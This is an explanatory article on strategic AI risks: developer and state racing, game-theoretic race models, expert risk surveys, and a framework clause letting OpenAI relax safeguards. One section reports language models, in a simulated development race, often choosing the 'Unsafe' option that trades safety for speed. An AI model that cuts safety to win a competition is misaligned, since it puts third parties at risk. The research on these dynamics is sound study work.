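# Strategic risks from AI: racing, instability between states, and harm to jobs and incomes

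## What are the strategic risks from AI?

Strategic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) arise from the incentives and positions of competing actors, mainly companies and states. They can cause harm even if no system malfunctions and nobody intends it. A company may release a model before it has finished testing it because a rival is about to release one. A government may see another country's AI programme as a threat and try to sabotage it. Employers may each replace staff with software to keep up with one another, until many people have lost their income and some of their political influence.

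### Misuse, accident and structure

In the late 2010s most analysts divided AI risk into misuse, where people use AI to do harm (for instance by faking a video of a politician), and accident, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm and away from what led up to it. They added a third category, structure, which covers how a technology changes the environment in which people compete and how that environment affects what people do with the technology.

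Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. An accident report would recommend better sensors or more careful engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that better engineers might have helped, but the next team would have worked under the same pressure.

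A rough test for a structural risk is therefore whether the danger would fall much if a more careful or better-meaning person replaced the one closest to the harm. If it would hardly fall, the remedy has to address the incentives. The categories overlap, since the Uber crash was also an accident. A purer case is the European railway system of 1914, which worked as its designers intended. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and so helped turn a crisis into a general war.

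Later authors have kept the category of structural harms but redrawn the others. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural harms. It also cautions that the structural risks of agents are mostly theoretical so far. This caution applies to the risks of many similarly trained agents taking over from human operators. It does not settle whether competition already leads companies to cut safety, or whether people are already losing jobs to AI.

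### Where the three risks sit in the wider literature

In *AI Governance*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Dafoe sorts the extreme risks from AI into four clusters. One is inequality, political turbulence and authoritarianism. Another is great-power war, which AI could make more likely by speeding up a crisis beyond human control, rewarding whoever strikes first, or shifting power between states. A third is the problem of controlling advanced AI systems. The fourth is "value erosion from competition", which includes racing. Dafoe argues that competitors may give up not only safety but also privacy, equality or a clean environment wherever these trade off against winning.

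*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the other common reference. It groups 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Racing has one subdomain, "competitive dynamics", and inequality has two, one for the concentration of power and one for lost jobs and worse work. War between great powers has no subdomain of its own, so anyone who uses the catalogue as a checklist could easily miss it. Parts of it appear under weapons, competitive dynamics (which includes a military arms race) and the risks of many AI systems interacting.

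Racing also gets little space in the frameworks. In an earlier edition of the catalogue, *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found that 21% of the documents mentioned competitive dynamics, but only 1% of the listed risks were about them. Unequal benefits and lost jobs each appeared in 41% of documents. These figures measure how often a risk is written about, not how large it is, and the experts whose ratings appear below put racing close to the top.

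### The competitors and their five races

A few companies and the governments of the United States and China matter most. The companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, and Alibaba and Moonshot in China. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (Kahl and Mitre, 2025) put China's best models only months behind the American ones, and the gap is still a matter of months in late 2026.

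These companies already sell strong AI systems. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the best systems of mid-2026 as working at expert level in many professional fields. The length of task that an AI agent can finish alone has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, and the recent pace is faster. Businesses are adopting AI quickly. The share of American companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August.

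The US and Chinese governments have both made AI a national project, but with different emphases. Lawfare reported that the White House opened its AI Action Plan by stating that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. China's AI+ initiative sets goals for building AI into nearly every part of the economy. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) compared these strategies and found that both include work on risk, but neither government treats skill at managing risk as a significant source of national advantage.

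Jackson takes from Kahl and Mitre, and from another analyst named Predd, the idea that the two countries are running five races at once:

- to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks;
- to adopt AI across the national economy;
- to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres, models and technical standards;
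- to put AI to military and intelligence use;
- to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each side drops safeguards because the other might.

A country can lead in one area of AI competition and trail in the others. Kahl and Mitre judged that the United States was narrowly ahead in developing AGI but much weaker elsewhere, since China installs more industrial robots than any other country and offers subsidised AI infrastructure to poorer states that American firms tend to neglect. They also doubted that reaching the frontier first would be decisive, because models of similar power soon become widely available.

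### Some basic concepts

Most of the terms used to describe racing come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose there are two developers, A and B. Each can be careful and test its model thoroughly, or be fast and release it early. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented.

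| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs in all four cells follow the same rule. Each developer starts with 3, gains 1 if it is fast, and loses 2 if its rival is fast, because the rival takes its customers and exposes it to the effects of a dangerous release. If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both choose to be fast and end up with 2 each.

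That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing only its own. Both actors would have done better, with 3 each, if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side has the same best choice whatever the other does, but both lose by making it. It arises here from an externality, a harm or benefit to others that an actor ignores when choosing. When A is fast, A gains 1 and B loses 2, but A considers only its own gain. An unsafe model may also harm people who neither bought nor built it, which adds to the harm the actors ignore.

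In the example, the dilemma exists only if a developer's gain from its own speed, *g*, is above zero and below the harm that speed does to its rival, *c*. If haste is bad for the hasty developer, *g* is negative and both developers will be careful without any rule. This is the best reason to doubt that competition always erodes safety. Buyers will pay more for a safe car because they are the ones at risk, so manufacturers compete to provide one. Competition fails to protect safety when the harm falls on third parties. Which case describes frontier AI depends on how much of the harm from a disaster its developer would bear, which formal race models examine in detail.

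In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to defend itself make other states less safe, so they arm in turn and everyone ends up in more danger. In economics, the labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work, while the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as land, machines and software.

### How experts rate the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the 24 risks in the MIT catalogue over the five years from late 2025 to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

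For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carry on as they are and one in which they adopt "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

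With no new precautions, competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5, level at the top with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm (95% interval: 12.0% to 21.6%). The concentration of power scored 3.47, with an 18.0% chance. With precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 7% for competitive dynamics, but only to 11% for the concentration of power. It was also 11% for inequality and unemployment.

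Racing may not be easier to fix than inequality, although one expert described inequality as deeply entrenched in economic and social systems. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall. They also deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

The percentages are averages of experts' beliefs. No AI race has yet ended in a catastrophe, so there are no observed frequencies to use instead, and nobody has checked this panel's forecasts against events. The figures may be too high because experts rated only the fields they claimed to know (68 of the 272 listed competitive dynamics and 66 listed inequality), and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. In earlier research, specialists also often gave extreme outcomes higher odds than generalist forecasters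 with good track records did. The interval from 12.0 to 21.6 shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but it does not correct for any bias they share.

The definition of catastrophe matters as much. It covers both a $100 billion loss and a permanent dictatorship, though the first is far less severe, and an expert on unemployment may have been thinking of money while an expert on racing was thinking of deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at roughly 800 million deaths put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The study is therefore better evidence of how the risks rank than of how large they are. Specialists place racing and concentrated power among the gravest AI risks of the next few years. The study gives no separate estimate for war between great powers because the catalogue has no category for it.

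Large companies seldom mention these dangers in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues read the annual reports and other documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics or the concentration of power. A company may manage a risk without writing about it, and the sample leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not publicly traded. Still, a company has an obvious reason to discuss discrimination or fraud before it discusses a race, because its own staff can work on those problems but it cannot stop a race alone.

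### How the three risks connect

All three risks stem from the wealth and power that AI could bring. Dafoe describes AI as a general purpose technology, an input to many kinds of work, as steam power and electricity were. He adds that it is a strategic technology, because the countries that master such technologies gain wealth and power relative to others. A developer or government that expects such a large gain has reason to hurry and to accept dangers it would otherwise refuse. Its rivals have reason to be afraid, since they cannot easily tell a commercial programme from a military one when the same models and data centres serve both. They may decide to act before the gap becomes too wide to close. Within countries, much of the gain would come from AI doing work that people are now paid to do. The better AI does that work, the more income can shift from employees to the owners of the systems.

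Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit from advanced AI would go to the first country to build it. Jackson argues that the benefits, and the costs from accidents and disruption, would build up over years. In his illustration, which uses assumed numbers rather than estimates, a runner-up whose costs are only 5% lower eventually overtakes the winner. If the mechanism is right, finishing second is not a disaster, and the case for cutting safety or attacking a rival's data centres is much weaker. This would help workers less, because a capable system puts their jobs at risk whichever country builds it first.

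## Why would a developer that fears disaster still cut safety?

In the example of two developers above, a developer that would suffer from its own haste stays careful. Formal models of racing give several reasons why a company that fears disaster may still not hold back, even though an AI disaster it caused could ruin it along with everyone else. Most of these reasons depend on the fact that holding back does not remove the danger if a less careful rival then builds the system instead.

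### A race that only one team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI, and much later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ* (mu) with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

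A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so skill decides most races when *μ* is large, but a team that cuts corners can overtake almost anyone when *μ* is small.

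Take first the case in which no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same *s*. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win brings a gain of *s* × *e*. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Nobody gains by changing course when the two effects balance:

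*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Now let each team learn its own capability but nobody else's. Stronger teams still end up with higher scores, so a team wins if all its rivals are weaker, which happens with probability (*c*/*μ*)ⁿ⁻¹. A cut in safety costs *ε* times that probability, and it carries the team past rivals who are slightly stronger. Balancing gain and cost as before gives *s* × *e* × (*n* − 1) = *c* × (1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line solves this equation:

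*s* = *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again with a ceiling of 1.

The winner's capability averages *n* × *μ* / (*n* + 1), so the risk of disaster is 1 − (*n* × *μ*) / ((*n* + 1)(1 + *e*(*n* − 1))). Once *μ* passes 1 + *e*(*n* − 1), the strongest teams reach full safety and the risk becomes (1 + *e*(*n* − 1))ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ).

If every team can see every capability, only the gap between the two strongest, Δ (delta), matters. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by dropping below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore stops competing once *e* × *s* is no more than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without being undercut. The gap averages *μ*/(*n* + 1), which gives a risk of 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) as long as *μ* does not exceed *e*. When *μ* exceeds *e*, some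 gaps are wider than full safety requires. The excess width adds no safety, so (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) must be added to the risk.

For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 1, *μ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| ***e* = 1, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| ***e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

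The safest column is always the one where the teams know least. Nobody has measured enmity or *μ* for real developers, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

A team that does not know its own capability has to choose one level of safety whether it is strong or weak. Once it learns that it is weak, it has little to lose by cutting safety, because lower safety hurts a team only when it wins, and a weak team seldom wins. With *e* and *μ* both at 1, a team of capability 0.2 cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.1. If its rival is weaker still, it builds the first AI, with a 90% chance of disaster. Strong teams do not offset this by adding safety, since even a team of the highest possible capability chooses 0.5, the same level that every team chose before learning its capability.

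Learning the rival's capability as well can make the leader more or less careful. Suppose the leader has capability 0.9. Knowing only this, it chooses safety of 0.45. If it learns that its rival is at 0.7, it drops to 0.2, because a more careful leader would tempt that rival to undercut it. If the rival is at 0.1, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8. In the first row of the table these effects cancel exactly. When skill matters more, the risk is higher if teams know everyone's capability. The danger then comes from a close race, which requires only that two teams be near each other. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from a weak winner, which requires every team to be weak. At *μ* = 4 the risk is 8% when teams know only their own capability and 23% when they know everyone's.

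The bottom row of the table reverses this order because enmity enters the two formulas differently. Halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety when capabilities are public, from Δ to 2Δ (up to the ceiling of 1), but raises it by only a third when they are private, from *c*/2 to *c*/1.5. A trailing team that values its rival's success half as much as its own will give up the race if it can see that it is behind. When capabilities are private, a team can't see the gap, so it keeps cutting safety as a precaution against a rival that may already have been willing to lose.

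Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, looked for both patterns in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted, without proof, that it was mass-producing long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles in a hurry. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Sputnik launch in October 1957, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviet Union had a narrow lead, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite by January 1958. The cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it, and building more missiles is not quite the same as cutting safety.

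### Two countries and a shared disaster

Armstrong and colleagues let safety vary by degrees. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), instead gives each of two countries two options: develop AGI at a baseline pace, or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country imposes an expected loss *K* on both, from accidents, misuse or war. The table gives country 1's expected payoffs, and country 2's mirror them.

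| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *K* |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *K* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *K* |

Against a rival that accelerates, country 1 always does better by accelerating too. Against a rival that keeps to the baseline, it does better by accelerating only if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *K*.

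The left side is the value of the better odds a country gets by accelerating. When it exceeds *K*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, so the left side equals 2. With *K* at 1, a country whose rival stays at the baseline gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by not, so both accelerate and end up with 5 each. With *K* at 3, it would get only 5 by accelerating, so if both countries are at the baseline, neither has a reason to accelerate.

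A greater fear of disaster helps in this game but does not guarantee restraint. When *K* is 3, a country whose rival accelerates still gets 3 by accelerating too and only 1 by holding back, so mutual acceleration is also stable. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each side will be careful if it trusts the other to be careful, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that governments would need ways to check on each other before they could rely on that trust.

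### Deploying at an expected loss

*K*, the harm from a disaster, appears in both cells of the right-hand column of the table above. A country that assumes its rival will accelerate faces that harm whether or not it accelerates too, so the size of the harm doesn't affect its choice. Tan (2026) built a model around this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The one that deploys pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the system works and is worth *V*, of which the other player gets a share *S*. Otherwise both suffer a loss *D*. The expected payoffs are

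leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

A player prefers to lead when the first expression is larger than the second. The term with *D* is the same in both and cancels, so *V* must exceed *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*). But deployment is worth its risks only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). When *V* falls between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each player rushes to deploy a system with a negative expected payoff.

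Suppose *I* is 8, *π* is 0.8, *D* is 100 and *S* is zero. Players will then race to deploy any system worth more than 10, although deployment is worth its risks only if the system is worth more than 35. If it is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 20. Both would do better if neither deployed, since each would then get zero, but each would rather lead than follow. Doubling *D* to 200 raises the threshold for worthwhile deployment from 35 to 60 but leaves the threshold for racing at 10, so a worse disaster deters nobody and widens the range of reckless deployments. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

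The result depends heavily on what a player thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares leading with following a rival that deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of success. If waiting instead gave both sides a few more months of safety work, it would lower the risk, and *D* would count again. Abraham and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, but Tan replies that their game describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race already under way.

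### Many small developers or a few large ones

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion about companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. Above a critical number of companies, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

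The paper's main result is that if the same total resources are split among more companies, each puts a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are fewer companies than the critical number, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because some are left over for safety, but above that number they make it less safe.

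More competitors may not always mean more danger. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues mostly agree with the Chicago result. When enmity (*e*) is 1 and *μ* is 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60% if nobody knows any capability, and from 42% to 67% if all capabilities are public. But if teams know only their own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, the same increase in teams lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because it becomes very unlikely that all five teams are weak enough to gamble.

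Polborn had earlier found the reverse in a solo paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In it, players push an unsafe activity that threatens all of them once it passes some unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the group less reckless.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a third answer, using an economic model in which each company keeps its computing power when new ones enter. If every additional company adds its own danger, each may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The advice to merge developers therefore depends on assumptions about where a new entrant's resources come from and how its system adds to the danger. The claim that going from one developer to two adds pressure to race depends less on these assumptions,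 because a lone developer has no competitors.

### When being first is not everything

All of these models give a large advantage to whoever finishes first. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the most extreme, because the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by adding luck, so a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states mostly stay careful. As decisiveness rises, the race generally becomes more dangerous.

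Luck also changes the advice about information. In the main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a state roughly a 65% chance of winning. Below it, public knowledge is safer, because states that know they are far behind stop gambling. Even with luck included, a state that does not know even its own capability is still never more reckless than one that does, but this finding has little practical use because no government can choose to be so ignorant.

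Gan estimates how much the commercial prize matters with a model that follows three companies from the point where AI can automate programming to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At racing speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the model, a company with a one-year head start has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning the prize. If a head start counts for half as much, the companies slow down and the risk falls to 49%. If speed has no effect on who wins, the risk falls to 12%, compared with 6% under a rule that makes all three companies move at the pace that is best for them jointly.

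Each company also counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, which multiplies the effect of the prize. If each company had to count the whole danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce the assumed racing speed, so these numbers are not evidence that real companies race for the prize. They do show that, in this model, impatience and ignored harm alone are too weak to explain such a fast race.

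Sharing the benefits also weakens the incentive to cut safety in Tan's model. With the numbers used above, the suicide region disappears once the follower is assured of about 42% of the system's value. If Kahl and Mitre are right that rivals soon catch up, and the racers believe this, real races may be much milder than those in the theory.

A second mover may even have an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies sometimes delay too long because they want to learn from a rival's experience, and that premature deployment becomes more likely as companies' technologies grow more alike. But when Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser's system to cause a disaster too, both sides invested less in safety because each controlled only part of the risk.

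### Safety that does not slow a developer down

In the original model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. Real precautions need not involve this trade-off. Customers may pay for them, as they do for safe cars, and a public accident could cause a backlash that makes a hasty developer lose its lead, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues acknowledge but leave out of their game. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build on a common provider's technology and finds that competing over safety leads them to invest more in it. Competition therefore need not erode safety when safety is profitable, although fiercer competition between these companies also cuts their profits, which leaves them less money for any investment.

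Better safety techniques work differently because they also make speed less dangerous. Gan tested what would happen if safety research became 25% more productive. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed, but they speed up in response, so it falls only to 66%. If each company is forced to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, it also raises the share for capabilities research from 50% to 75%, taking computing power from customer services, and the risk settles at 54%. In both examples, safety work still reduces the risk, but racing cancels part of the gain.

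### Repeated choices and unequal fears

Companies and governments revisit their plans often, so the assumption of a single, final choice is the easiest to drop. Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which two countries choose a pace in every round, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. Until it arrives, both earn returns from ordinary AI. The countries can then agree to stay at the baseline pace unless one of them accelerates, in which case both accelerate for good. This works if AGI is probably many rounds away, both countries do better in the meantime by holding back than by racing, and each notices when the other cheats.

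The prisoner's dilemma can therefore be escaped. It returns in full if both sides know which round will be the last, because neither has anything to lose by cheating in that round. Since both expect cheating then, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A belief that AGI is close has much the same effect, as it lowers *p* and leaves little future cooperation to protect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at every moment. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of technology races between states, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

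The basic models assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, which makes their results more optimistic. Emery-Xu and colleagues let some states mind a disaster less than others, and suggest that autocracies might be such states because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. The idea that autocracies care less about technological disasters is a guess by analogy, but the mechanism works for any rival that cares less. The effect is stronger in Polborn's model, where the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can last, and everyone else matches that player.

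Players may agree on how bad a disaster would be but disagree about who is likely to cause one. If a player in Tan's model thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, leading becomes more attractive by *D* times the difference in the chance of success, so the more it fears disaster, the more reason it has to race. In the earlier example, with *D* at 100, suppose a player gives its own system an 80% chance of working and its rival's 75%. It will now race for any system worth more than 3.75, where the limit used to be 10. With *D* at 200, it would deploy a system of no commercial value just to keep the rival from going first.

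Two rival developers can each believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI as examples of this reasoning. The statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company racing for money would also have good reason to make them.

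## Does competition make developers less careful in practice?

How people act when a rival is close is better evidence than what executives say. Researchers have tested this with volunteers who play the role of developers to earn points, and there is also a record of real developers' policies, delays and releases.

### Volunteers in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more points that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player further ahead won 100 points, or the two split them if tied.

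Unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round lost everything with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who had done so in half the rounds faced half that risk. The loser faced no such risk. For a race of nine rounds, the expected length, the rules imply these average earnings for one player:

| One player's choices and the rival's | 10% group | 60% group | 90% group |
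|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe, rival always Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Always Unsafe, rival always Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Always Safe, rival always Unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Unsafe once, rival always Safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher levels, a pair that always chooses Unsafe does far worse than a pair that always chooses Safe. But a single Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who never chooses Unsafe, and even in the 90% group that round carries only a 10% chance of losing everything.

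Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. Neither held. People chose Unsafe almost equally often at both levels, perhaps because one Unsafe round was a tempting gamble at either. The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the regressions agree that the 10% group was the less careful one.)

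After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players also chose Unsafe more often if they were behind or had chosen it on their first move.

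### How much the patterns can support

Researchers who search their data after a prediction fails will find some patterns by chance, and they cannot test a pattern on the same data that suggested it. An exploratory result is therefore a reason to run another experiment. That reason is stronger when the pattern holds up under different analyses, and these two results differ in how well they do.

The response to a rival's last move appears in every version of the main regression that tests for it. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. It is significant at the 5% level in only one of the two full versions (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other), and it applies when both players have just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate has the opposite sign, meaning that players who were further ahead took more risks.

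Even the evidence that players respond to their rivals is weaker than it looks. Some pairs may contain two reckless people, whose choices would match even if neither reacted to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows for such differences between pairs, and in it both effects narrowly miss the threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057 for the rival's move and 0.064 for position). Testing players against a programmed rival that moved at random would settle the question, because the rival's recklessness could not depend on who it was playing.

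The experiment's design also limits how far its result applies to AI companies. Players risked only their own earnings, while the worry about AI is mostly harm to others. Any lead, however small, won the whole prize, which is the assumption that makes races in theoretical models most dangerous. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one.

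### The same race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, the human players had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

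The best predictor of Unsafe play also varied between models. It was a rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5, as it was for humans, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described its executive as keen on risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

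Such play probably does not amount to strategy. Pham and colleagues audited a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Its rate of Unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. Larger models may follow the game better, but the full audit did not cover them. The differences between models are a good reason not to use them as stand-ins for human developers, and do not independently support the finding that people copy reckless rivals.

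### Promises that depend on rivals

The frontier developers have published rules for what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Two of these sets of rules now make the company's precautions depend on what its competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, and sets safeguards for each. It lets OpenAI lower these requirements if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

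These conditions do limit OpenAI, but the minimum safeguards they require depend on the least careful competitor. If that competitor has almost none, OpenAI can easily be more protective. The condition about overall risk is stricter, though it counts only the risk OpenAI would add to an existing danger. Players in Tan's model of racing reason in a similar way. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause a day after OpenAI published it.

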